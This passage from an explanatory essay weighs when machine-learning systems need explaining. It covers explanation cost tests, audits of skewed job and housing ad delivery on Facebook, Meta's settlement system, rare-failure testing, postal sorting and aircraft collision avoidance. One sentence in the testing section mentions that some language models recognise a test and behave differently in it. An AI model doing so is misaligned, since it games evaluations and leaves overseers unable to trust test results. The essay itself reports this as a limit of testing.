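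p × d × L > c + Δp × L.

The figures that follow are illustrative. For an advertisement, let p be 0.3, meaning that three in ten showings go to something other than the best candidate. Let d be 0.1, which is generous when nobody reviews the choices, and let L be $0.002, the loss in the auction above. The saving is $0.00006 per showing. A reviewer paid $30 an hour earns that much in about seven thousandths of a second, so any explanation that a person had to read would cost more than it saved.

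For a loan, let p be 0.05, d be 0.2 and L be $5,000. The saving is $50 per decision. If a loan officer spends 20 minutes on the explanation at the same wage, c is $10, and explaining each decision clearly pays as long as the model stays as accurate. The answer changes if a readable model makes more errors:

| Added error (Δp) | Cost of explaining (c + Δp × L) | Saving (p × d × L) | Does explaining pay? |
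|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $50 | Yes |
| 0.4 percentage points | $30 | $50 | Yes |
| 0.8 percentage points | $50 | $50 | Break-even |
| 1.2 percentage points | $70 | $50 | No |

The lender should therefore accept an increase in the error rate from 5% to just under 5.8%. This limit is slightly too strict, because the test assumes that nobody corrects any of the added errors. If the loan officer catches a fifth of those too, the limit is 6%. This calculation doesn't show whether readable models make more errors.

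Dividing both sides by L gives Δp < p × d − c/L. Raising the stakes therefore makes the cost of producing the explanation negligible, but the limit on Δp never exceeds p × d, which is one percentage point for the loan. Even if an error loses $5 million instead of $5,000, a much less accurate model is not justified, because the added errors cost as much as the ones the explanation helps to correct. The value of d matters far more. If explanations let people correct half of the errors instead of a fifth, the limit rises to 2.3 points. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model unchanged, so Δp is zero, but d may be low if the explanation misrepresents what the model computes.

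The cost test works only when someone can estimate how often an error will happen and what it will cost. That excludes unanticipated errors, the kind that make incompleteness hard to deal with. The test also counts an explanation as useful only when it corrects an error, so it leaves out explanations that people are owed or that they want in order to learn from the model.

### Explanations for engineers

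Saving $0.00006 per advertisement adds up to $600,000 over ten billion advertisements. *Dynamic Click Destinations* (2026) describes a platform that shows hundreds of billions of advertisements a day, so it would show ten billion in about an hour. Explaining every showing would still not be worthwhile, because ten billion explanations at a hundredth of a cent each would cost $1 million. But if an engineer finds a single fault that causes a tenth of the errors, the fix applies to all later showings, and a $50,000 investigation would pay for itself within minutes. Explanations for engineers can therefore be worthwhile even when explanations of individual decisions are not, provided that the errors have a common cause, since an investigation cannot recover losses that come from the ordinary unpredictability of clicks.

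This partly supports an objection from the statistician Roger Peng (2017) in *When do we need interpretability?*. He says a viewer who gets a good film recommendation from Netflix doesn't care how the system chose it, but a lack of interpretability is fine only "until it's not". When something goes wrong, the people responsible need to find out why, and they can't fix the system without knowing what to adjust. Peng expects the division between uses that need interpretability and uses that don't to disappear eventually. The sum above supports the same weaker conclusion as the postal sorting example, that engineers may need explanations that users can do without.

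Molnar similarly says in *Importance of Interpretability* that interpretation helps with debugging even in low-risk uses such as film recommendation, both during development and after release. His example is an image classifier that mistakes some huskies for wolves. An interpretation method shows that the classifier has learned to treat snow in the picture as a sign of a wolf, which suggests what to fix.

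In 2013, Google's engineers tested feature hashing, which saves memory by making unrelated features share a weight but makes it hard to tell what a given weight refers to. They could not shrink the model below several billion features without a noticeable loss, so hashing saved little memory, and they preferred to keep features they could read. They also built a tool that showed a model's performance by country, search topic, page layout and other groupings, because a small average improvement could hide a decline in one country or topic.

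Engineers can sometimes find a fault without looking inside the model. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in Microsoft's search advertising, where a model estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search, as judged against a written standard. When the scores left the model, they differed from the actual share of relevant advertisements by an average of 1.6 percentage points in one region and 1.9 in another. By the time the scores reached the auction, the differences had grown to 7.8 and 8.1 points, although the model had not changed.

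The engineers separated three possible causes: errors already present in the scores, a change in the mix of high and low scores, and a change among advertisements with similar scores. Almost all of the deterioration came from the third. A filter between the model and the auction removed some candidates, and the ones it kept were less often relevant than others with about the same score. This can happen even to a perfectly calibrated model, but only if the filter's choices depend on something related to relevance that the score does not capture.

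Somani and colleagues then corrected the scores where the auction uses them, fitting the correction to advertisements that had passed the filter. In a 20-day live test, this reduced the error before the auction by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The system showed 3.1% and 9.2% fewer advertisements, users clicked on a larger share of them, and revenue did not change significantly.

The case supports Peng's claim that an opaque system can suddenly need investigation, but the fix in this case was outside the model. Explaining individual relevance scores would probably not have revealed the fault, since the scores were accurate for the full set of candidates. The engineers found it by comparing predictions with outcomes at each stage. They could do so because human judges had rated advertisements that no user ever saw and that therefore had no click records.

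### Which uses researchers have exempted

Rudin, Chen and colleagues are among the strongest advocates of interpretable models, but in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) they say that interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions such as advertising. They say the same of decisions for which the model is completely reliable and the explanation would be trivial, such as reporting that a mammogram shows no lesion, and of outputs that people can check or change afterwards, such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan.

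Each exemption corresponds to a small term in the cost test. In advertising, L is small. A completely reliable model makes no errors, so p is zero. A doctor who can see both the scan and the outline can correct a bad outline without knowing how the model drew it, so an explanation adds little to d.

The mammogram example depends on the model being "completely reliable". Suppose a model misses a lesion in one case in a thousand, a missed lesion costs the equivalent of $500,000, and an explanation would help a radiologist catch a tenth of the misses. Explanations would then save $50 per scan, the same as for the loan. So a very accurate model still needs to explain itself if its errors are expensive enough. Rudin and colleagues likewise think that a self-driving car crash without any available reason would cause problems even if the cars were very reliable.

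Other lists make similar distinctions. In *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) say that predicting a patient's risk of death requires more explanation than placing an advertisement. Molnar exempts a hobbyist's model that predicts where his friends will go on holiday, since the worst result is slight embarrassment. But he says the exemption ends if the hobbyist builds a business on the model, because wrong predictions could then lose money or serve some groups of people worse than others. The model and its accuracy are the same in both cases, so any list that names only a technology leaves out the consequences of errors, which determine whether the model needs explaining.

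### What counts as low stakes

One test is whether someone can undo the error. A poorly chosen ad needs no undoing, since the next page will show a different one. A borrower who is refused a loan can apply elsewhere, but she may already have lost the house she wanted to buy. Someone also has to notice an error before they can undo it, and an advertiser will have trouble discovering that the system underestimated an ad's click rate if the system never shows the ad.

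It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose a lender wrongly turns down an applicant who would have repaid. The applicant might lose $5,000 by having to borrow on worse terms, while the lender loses perhaps $500 in profit. With the earlier values of p and d, an explanation is worth $50 if we count the applicant's loss but only $5 if we count the lender's. If the explanation costs $10, a lender that considered only its own losses would not provide it. A decision is therefore low-stakes only if the person affected has little to lose, and that person usually doesn't decide whether an explanation is provided.

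Advertising passes this test for viewers but less clearly for advertisers. With correct estimates in the example above, A wins and pays $1.80 a click, which is B's score of 1.8 cents divided by A's click-through rate of 1%. With the miscalibrated estimate, B wins, but its true click-through rate is lower than predicted, so the platform earns an average of 1.5 cents per showing instead of 1.8. Because the platform shares in the loss, it has a reason to correct the error.

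A smaller error can change the price without changing the winner. If the model predicts 0.48% for B instead of 0.45%, A still wins, but B's higher score raises the price A pays to $1.92. Hummel and McAfee's measure gives this error a cost of zero, because the right advertisement appeared and the extra money only moved from the advertiser to the platform. The advertiser pays about 7% more for each click, or $12,000 more over 100,000 clicks, and has no easy way to find out.

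That sum also shows why the cost of a single decision can be misleading. Small losses spread at random over millions of people leave nobody much worse off, and the total is mainly a reason for engineers to improve the model. If the same error keeps affecting the same advertiser, the losses add up for one business, which might reasonably want an explanation. The stakes can also be much higher when an advertisement offers a job or housing.

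Face recognition passes these tests in some uses and fails them in others. *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016) lists it with chess as an application that developers can appropriately build, test and deploy without interpretation. That is reasonable for sorting holiday photographs, where a mistake puts a picture in the wrong album. But in January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft from a shop and held him for about 30 hours after face recognition software wrongly matched an image from a security video to his driving-licence photograph. Police elsewhere in the United States have also arrested the wrong person after a false match. Releasing someone does not undo the arrest, and the person arrested has no say in how the police use the software.

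In the same paper, Krause and colleagues say that interpretability is highly desirable when models make important decisions about people. This is a better rule than the paper's example, and it would cover a police search whatever the technology.

How an accurate system is used also affects how often it produces errors. Suppose software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A phone that compares one stranger's face with its owner's will almost never make that mistake. A police search that compares one image with ten million photographs will produce about ten false matches, so even if the culprit is in the collection, most of the people the search picks out will be innocent.

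Williams's case also shows a limit of the exemption for outputs that people can check. A security contractor checked the match by picking Williams out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the theft only on video, so her choice added little independent evidence. A doctor checking the outline of a heart can compare it with the scan, but the contractor could only judge whether two faces looked alike, the same comparison the software had already got wrong. An explanation that pointed to similar eyes or a similar jaw would have had the same weakness. Evidence of where Williams had been at the time of the theft would have been a much better check.

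## Advertisements whose errors are not cheap

A shoe shop and an employer can compete in the same advertising auction, and the same model can predict the clicks for both. Someone who never sees the employer's vacancy may miss a better-paid job and will probably never find out that it existed, whereas missing the shoe advertisement loses her almost nothing. In the cost test, the error rate may be identical for both, but L, the loss from each error, is far larger for the vacancy.

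US federal law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of housing, employment and credit, and early concern focused on advertisers who broke it. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica bought housing advertisements on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later settled several lawsuits and stopped letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit target people by age, gender or postcode. But *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) points out that targeting determines only who can see an advertisement. The platform's delivery system then uses predictions and competing bids to select who does see it, and the advertiser may be unaware of any resulting skew.

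### Why a neutral advertisement reached more men

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran a plain Facebook advertisement in 191 countries that offered information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They aimed it at all adults and initially bid up to 20 cents a click. Facebook showed it to over 20% more men than women. An earlier version of the paper, Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), gives the raw counts, from which the percentages in the fourth column follow:

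| Age | Showings to men | Showings to women | Extra showings to men | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

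Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that price caused the skew. Women are more expensive to reach because other advertisers, especially sellers of household goods, compete harder for their attention. The system is unlikely to have learned that women ignore such advertisements, since women in every age group clicked more often than men. Lambrecht and Tucker also found no shortage of women on the platform, and the skew was unrelated to national figures on women's education, employment and general inequality.

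The average click rate across the campaigns was 0.167% for women and 0.131% for men. At 20 cents a click, a thousand showings were therefore worth 33 cents to the careers site if women saw them and 26 cents if men did. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best rival bids are 40 cents per thousand for women and 20 cents for men. The careers advertisement then loses every auction for women and wins every auction for men, although women are more likely to click on it. Every click prediction is exact and the highest-value advertisement always wins, so Hummel and McAfee's measure of economic loss is zero.

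The evidence on prices is indirect. According to slides on the study from the Technology Policy Institute (2017), the campaigns paid an average of about 9 cents a click for both sexes. The researchers therefore collected the platform's suggested bids for each group, which were about 5 cents higher for women. The equal prices are consistent with their explanation, because an advertiser pays only for the auctions it wins, and it would have lost the auctions for women who were more expensive to reach. Similar campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men. Tucker told Scientific American, in *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, that the same economics would apply to housing, insurance or shoes.

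Lambrecht and Tucker argue that publishing the algorithm would not have helped regulators foresee this. Regulators would probably have found code that minimises advertisers' costs, which looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what other advertisers pay for women's attention. An advertiser who did know would still have had trouble correcting the imbalance. When the researchers tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the campaigns because federal law forbids aiming a job advertisement at one sex.

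### Budgets, pictures and predicted interest

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50, keeping its content and target audience the same. Men made up more than 55% of the people who saw it when the budget was very small, but less than 45% when it was large. An employer with little money could therefore reach fewer women without making any choice about gender.

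Price explained only part of the skew in who saw the advertisements. With equal budgets, an advertisement for bodybuilding went to an audience that was over 75% male, and one for cosmetics to an audience over 90% female. Most of this skew came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the pictures during a run, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. They then made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures about 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the invisible masculine pictures still went to an audience that was about 58% male, compared with 44% for the feminine ones. Viewers' reactions to the pictures could not have caused that difference, so Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically and predicting who would be interested.

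The researchers used the same system to advertise 11 kinds of work, with five pictures for each. The advertisements ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which list it. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's location indicated race. The audience for lumber jobs was about 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. In a similar test of housing advertisements, the estimated share of white viewers ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale.

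Competition from other advertisers cannot explain why one job advertisement reached a different audience from another, since all of them faced the same rivals. The results apply only to the advertisements the researchers bought. A different lumber company's advertisement, with another picture and budget, might reach a different audience. Ali and colleagues also distinguish skew, which is any such difference in audience, from discrimination. Few people would object if a country music advertisement reached mostly white users, but a similar skew for jobs may be illegal.

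A click model can produce large skews in who sees an advertisement even when its predictions are exactly right. Suppose an employer bids $1 a click, 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women would click, and the best rival score is always 1 cent. The advertisement scores 1.2 cents for a man and wins, but scores 0.8 cents for a woman and loses. If half the audience are women, no woman sees the vacancy, even though women make up 40% of the people who would have clicked. Rival scores vary in practice, so skews are usually less extreme, but the auction can still turn a modest difference in interest into a much larger difference in who hears about a job.

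Accurate click predictions can also direct harmful advertisements to the people most likely to be hurt. Lambrecht and Tucker mention predatory lending as a kind of advertising whose audience may matter to society. People who are short of money may well be the most likely to click on an offer of quick cash, and an accurate model will identify them. A convincing scam also gets more clicks, which raises its score. Explaining why the model expected someone to click would do little to protect that person, but checking the advertiser might.

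### Separating skew from qualifications

A platform could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men are qualified for the work. US employment law allows some preferences based on qualifications that a job really requires. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test that takes this defence into account. They advertised pairs of similar jobs at companies with different proportions of men and women. For example, Domino's and Instacart both need delivery drivers, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

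Each pair ran at the same time and targeted the same audience. If delivery depended only on qualifications, the two advertisements should have reached about the same share of women. On Facebook, the shares differed by a statistically significant amount in all nine trials, three for each pair. For example, Facebook showed the Instacart advertisement to a larger share of women than the Domino's one, and Instacart's existing workforce also had a larger share of women.

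On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference, and one just passed the threshold. Chance alone could easily account for that one, because nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% probability of producing at least one false alarm. But the LinkedIn trials could also have missed a moderate skew. In one of them, women made up 233 of the 474 Domino's showings for which the researchers could infer sex, and 232 of 426 for Instacart, or 49% and 54%. The test divides the difference between two such shares by its standard error:

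Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, s is the share for both advertisements combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of showings. Ignoring its sign, Z is about 1.6, below the threshold of 1.96. With samples this small, only a difference of more than about 6.5 percentage points would have counted as significant. For the sales jobs on Facebook, by contrast, Z was at least 11.

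Advertisers usually ask the platform to find people likely to apply, so the researchers repeated the Facebook tests with a setting that aims to reach as many people as possible. The skew shrank but remained significant in at least two of the three trials for every pair. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore could not explain all of it. Korolova told The Intercept (2021) that past clicks might explain the pattern, but that Facebook would then be overruling advertisers who had asked for a broad audience.

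### How Meta agreed to limit the skew

The US housing department sued Facebook over discriminatory housing advertisements in 2019. In 2022 the Department of Justice and Meta (formerly Facebook) reached a settlement that required changes to ad delivery itself. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting Variance Reduction System and tests it from outside the company.

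The system applies when an advertiser declares that an advertisement is for housing. Meta later extended it voluntarily to jobs and credit. The system first calculates a benchmark from everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms. The benchmark is the share of all advertisements shown to these people in the past 30 days that went to each sex and to each of four racial groups. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postcode.

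Once the advertisement is running, the system compares these benchmark shares with the shares of its own showings that have gone to each group:

variance = ½ Σ |benchmark share − delivered share|.

The variance here is roughly the share of showings that would have to move between groups to match the benchmark. It is different from the variance in statistics. If women's benchmark share is 55% and they have received 40% of the showings, the variance is ½(0.15 + 0.15), or 15%.

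Another model then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two sets of shares closer together. Its inputs include the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of each potential viewer, but not that person's recorded sex or estimated race. The advertiser learns nothing about these adjustments. Among housing advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, Meta must keep the variance at or below 10% for sex in 91.7% of them and for race in 81%. An outside reviewer checks the figures every four months.

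Imana and colleagues tested the system by labelling harmless advertisements, such as one for golf, as housing. They ran 36 pairs in which only one copy had the label, with a budget of $20 each. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In the 18 that measured sex, the variance was usually below 5% even without the system.

These results show that the system changes delivery substantially, but they are weaker evidence that it moves delivery toward the right benchmark. The researchers could not see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the copies that the system had adjusted. Those audiences were therefore likely to be close to the estimate, and the comparison would not have revealed it if Meta had consistently used the wrong benchmark.

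Along with the reduction, the test found that the adjusted copies reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per thousand people reached. The system had less effect on job and credit advertisements, for which the settlement sets no targets. The audience for a hair-product advertisement was 60–65% Black without the system, 43–44% when the advertisement was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as a job or credit offer.

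A platform can also satisfy the settlement's measure without helping anyone. The measure counts showings instead of people, so if the benchmark were an equal split between men and women, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. A platform can also reduce the variance by showing an advertisement less often to the group that had been seeing it more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advertisement, both groups saw less of it.

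The targets also give small and large campaigns equal weight. They allow 19% of advertisements to exceed the 10% limit for race. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data, and found that a platform exempting the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all showings. Housing campaigns may have a different mix of sizes, and the calculation doesn't show that Meta exempts its largest advertisements.

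A simpler method did better in their tests. They split the $20 equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, and advertisers often lack the data to split a budget this way, though Meta could do it for them. The method is also much easier to understand, since anyone can see how much money went to each group.

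### Rulings on job advertisements in Europe

Regulators elsewhere have also judged Meta by the audiences its system produces. On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users. The campaign group Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann brought the case, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intends it.

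Dotto reports for CNN, in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, that the institute found Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women. The institute said Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this. The institute's opinions are not legally binding. Later in 2025, France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, also ruled against Facebook's delivery of job advertisements.

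The European Union's AI Act goes further by imposing duties before anyone has shown harm. It classifies systems that place targeted job advertisements as high-risk, in the same entry as systems that filter applications, but has no similar entry for housing or loan advertisements. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties for this category until 2 December 2027. The duties include testing, human oversight, and ensuring that businesses using a system can interpret its output. The Act therefore treats outcome checks and some interpretability as complementary.

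### What "Why am I seeing this ad?" leaves out

Facebook already lets users ask why they are seeing an advertisement, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose the main parameters that determine who sees each one. Ali and colleagues report that Andreou and colleagues audited Facebook's explanations in 2018 and found them incomplete and at times misleading.

Every advertisement in the job experiments had the same targeting, so even a complete account of the advertiser's choices would not have revealed the skew. A woman who saw the cashier vacancy and a man who saw the lumber vacancy could have received the same truthful explanation, that the advertiser was looking for adults on a list of North Carolina voters. The difference came from the platform's predictions. The EU duty is worded broadly enough to cover those predictions too, but a platform could truthfully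 say of almost every advertisement that "predicted interest" was a factor.

The people with most reason to complain never see the advertisement, so they can't click on it for an explanation. Ali and colleagues give the example of a user who can't see or correct Facebook's judgement that she is uninterested in working at a lumber yard. With newspapers, she could at least pick up one aimed at other readers and look at the vacancies.

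An explanation of one decision about whether to show a job advertisement also would not reveal a pattern across thousands of decisions. A predicted click-through rate of 0.8% might be a good reason not to show the advertisement to one person. To find out that women are missing the vacancy, someone has to compare how often many men and women are shown it.

### What outcome audits can and cannot replace

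None of these researchers could inspect the delivery model. They found the skew by buying advertisements and counting who saw them, and the settlement limits the skew by constraining the counts. The high stakes made scrutiny necessary, but in these cases outside tests provided much of it without making the model interpretable.

The cost test helps explain why. Suppose one showing in 10,000 leads to a hire, and the job is worth $5,000 more to the person hired than her alternative. A missed showing then costs the viewer 50 cents on average, 250 times the loss in the earlier auction example. With the same values of p and d (0.3 and 0.1), explaining a showing would save 1.5 cents, which pays for less than two seconds of a reviewer's time. But if a system wrongly diverts a million showings from women to men, about 100 women miss a job, so the totals are worth checking even though each choice isn't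 worth explaining.

Outcome audits, however, require time, money and data from the platform. The 2021 job study by Imana and colleagues took several months and cost nearly $5,000 in advertising and related expenses. LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from location, which the platform withheld for 31% to 44% of showings in the trials they list. The official reviewer of Meta's housing system has more data but cannot independently check the counts that Meta supplies, and receives no information about costs.

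An auditor also has to know what to look for. The researchers who compared Domino's with Instacart already suspected that the audience shown each company's advertisement would follow the makeup of its existing workforce. Meta's system measures sex and race separately, so it can miss a problem that affects a combination of them. Suppose the audience for a housing advertisement has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and the platform shows it only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. Women get half the showings, and so do Black users, which matches their shares of the audience. Both variances are therefore zero, even though no Black women or white men see the advertisement.

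Someone who could read the model might notice such a pattern without having suspected it, as the pneumonia researchers did with asthma. But the skew in the careers advertisement came from rival bids and would not have appeared in the delivery code, so an investigator may need to understand the model, the market and the results. The remedy also depends on the cause. A larger budget might restore the balance when women are expensive to reach, but it may do little when the model predicts from a picture that they won't be interested.

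Ali and colleagues separated those two causes by changing one input at a time, much as a post-hoc method does with a black box. They had no access to the platform's calculations, so they had to use live advertisements. Imana and colleagues (2025) suggest giving auditors the scores that determine who wins each auction, with protections for users' privacy. An auditor could then see whether a job advertisement reached fewer women because the model predicted few clicks from them or because a shop had outbid the employer.

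## When long testing can replace explanation

Most advertising systems can go unexplained because their errors do little harm. Errors in aircraft collision avoidance are far more serious, so the case for leaving those systems unexplained depends on testing. Doshi-Velez and Kim do not specify how much testing is enough. They also say that for complex tasks "the end-to-end system is almost never completely testable", so few dangerous systems seem able to qualify for an exemption through testing.

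The two statements are compatible, because testers can estimate how often a system fails without listing every way it might fail. A large random sample of real cases will contain each kind of failure about as often as it occurs in use, including kinds nobody has imagined. But the test cases must resemble the cases in use and be numerous enough to reveal rare failures. Conditions must also stay much as they were during the test, and someone has to notice the failures.

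### How many successes are enough

A tester who sees no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. The approximation works well for more than 30 trials.

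In the earlier mammogram example, a model missed a lesion in one scan in 1,000, and explanations were worth $50 a scan. To rule out a miss rate that high, a hospital needs 3,000 scans without a miss. If one scan in 100 contains a lesion, those 3,000 scans include only about 30 lesions, so the model might still miss a tenth of them:

| Scans without a miss | Lesions among them | Upper limit on misses per scan | Upper limit on misses per lesion | Most that explanations could save per scan |
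|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | $50 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $5 |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | $0.50 |

Testing can therefore replace explanation by lowering the highest plausible value of p in the cost test. If producing and reading an explanation costs $10 a scan, 15,000 scans without a miss would be enough to replace it.

The rule assumes that testers would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that a report of no harm means little until readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If testers notice only one failure in ten, the limit rises from 3/n to 30/n. The limit may also be much higher for some people. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, applies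 the rule to age and sex groups separately. A trial of 3,000 people that includes 60 over the age of 85 cannot rule out a risk of up to 5% for that group.

Even a large test can inflate a model's score if its cases are unrepresentative. Rudin and colleagues cite a fertility-treatment model whose reported AUC was too high because the sample contained many obvious cases. Suppose a model ranks a good embryo above a poor one only 60% of the time when the choice is hard. If half the comparisons in the test involve embryos that anyone would reject, and the model gets all of those right, its AUC is 0.8. Some language models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

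### Reading addresses

Postal sorting comes close to meeting all these conditions. The US Postal Service has sorted printed addresses by machine since the mid-1960s and handwritten ones since 1996, according to Srihari and Setlur in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*. A computer scans the envelope and compares what it reads with a database of valid addresses. If it finds a match, a printer adds a barcode for later machines to read. Otherwise the computer sends a picture to an operator, who types in the address. Common reasons for failure are a missing "SW" in a street address, illegible writing and a letter that has slipped out of line with the envelope's window.

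Between 1996 and 2004, the share of letters that the computers could code rose from 35% to 90%, and the number that operators had to handle fell from 24 billion a year to 6 billion. USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) puts the readable share at about 99%. The one remaining centre for human operators, in Salt Lake City, receives about 2.3 million images a day. USPS's *Postal Facts* gives rates of nearly 98% for hand-addressed letters and 99.5% for machine-printed ones. Some of the improvement since the 1990s is probably because people now send far fewer handwritten letters, which are harder for computers to read.

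These figures are read rates, so they can include addresses that the machine read confidently but wrongly. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems* treats the error rate as a separate measure and explains that it is harder to get because someone has to establish the right answer for every image, which is extremely expensive. The paper describes a proposed test set of one million recent handwritten images from at least 120 of the 251 sites where the system ran, with a smaller sample for checking errors. Such a test would resemble real use about as closely as any test can.

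The closest figure to an error rate in *Postal Facts* is for a machine that sorts small packages with 99.95% accuracy, or one mistake in 2,000. This rate would be intolerable in aviation but is tolerable in the post, partly because the address stays on the envelope, where a carrier or the wrong recipient can read it and send the item on. The system also sends any address it can't match to a human reader instead of guessing. *Importance of Interpretability* adds that nobody is hoping to learn anything new about the task from the model.

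### How an aircraft system chooses an advisory

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains how it works. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and estimates their distance, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then extends both flight paths in straight lines to find how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be at that point. For example, two aircraft ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will be closest in 40 seconds.

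If both the time and the distance are small, the unit calculates what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended. It assumes the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter g. It chooses the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

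TCAS doesn't fit the 2017 claim well. Doshi-Velez and Kim were discussing machine learning systems that compute their output without human intervention. TCAS computes its advice that way, but pilots have to carry it out, and its logic was not learned from data. A report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop TCAS, describes how engineers carefully developed its rules of thumb over decades. Engineers can read those rules, but there are so many that they are hard to revise.

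The successor, ACAS X, is closer to a black box. It replaces the rules with a table of numbers that took up about 300 megabytes in 2012. Once a second, the system estimates where the aircraft are and looks up the action with the lowest expected cost. A computer fills in the table beforehand by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision:

J(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ].

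Here s is the current situation, a is a possible advisory (or none), and c is the immediate cost of that choice, such as disturbing the pilots. The sum is the expected cost of the next situation, s′. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collision costs 10,000 and an advisory costs 1. If issuing no advisory leaves a one in 1,000 chance of collision, the expected cost is 10. If telling the pilot to climb reduces the chance to one in 20,000, the expected cost is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the system issues the advisory.

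MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from a Massachusetts computing centre, calls this machine learning. The term is loose, because the method does not learn from past cases with known right answers. Engineers choose the costs and supply a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

The engineers checked the result by plotting slices of a simplified table. They found a notch where the best action was to delay an alert when the two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, but it makes sense, since a short wait may reveal which aircraft will end up higher. The plots also showed no alerts in the last five seconds before a collision, because the simplified model assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The full model allows for a range of delays.

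The developers then tested ACAS X in simulation on more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had set off TCAS alerts. Near-collisions are too rare in such records to measure directly, so they also generated encounters from a statistical model of US airspace. Other simulations tested particular procedures, sometimes with pilot or controller mistakes deliberately included, as well as very unlikely encounters that were hard to resolve.

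In these tests, a near-collision was 4.8% as likely with ACAS X as with no system, and 9.0% as likely with TCAS, so ACAS X reduced the risk by about 46% relative to TCAS. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall, but it issued 38% more on approaches to parallel runways because the model used to build the table did not include such approaches.

### What testing missed before Überlingen

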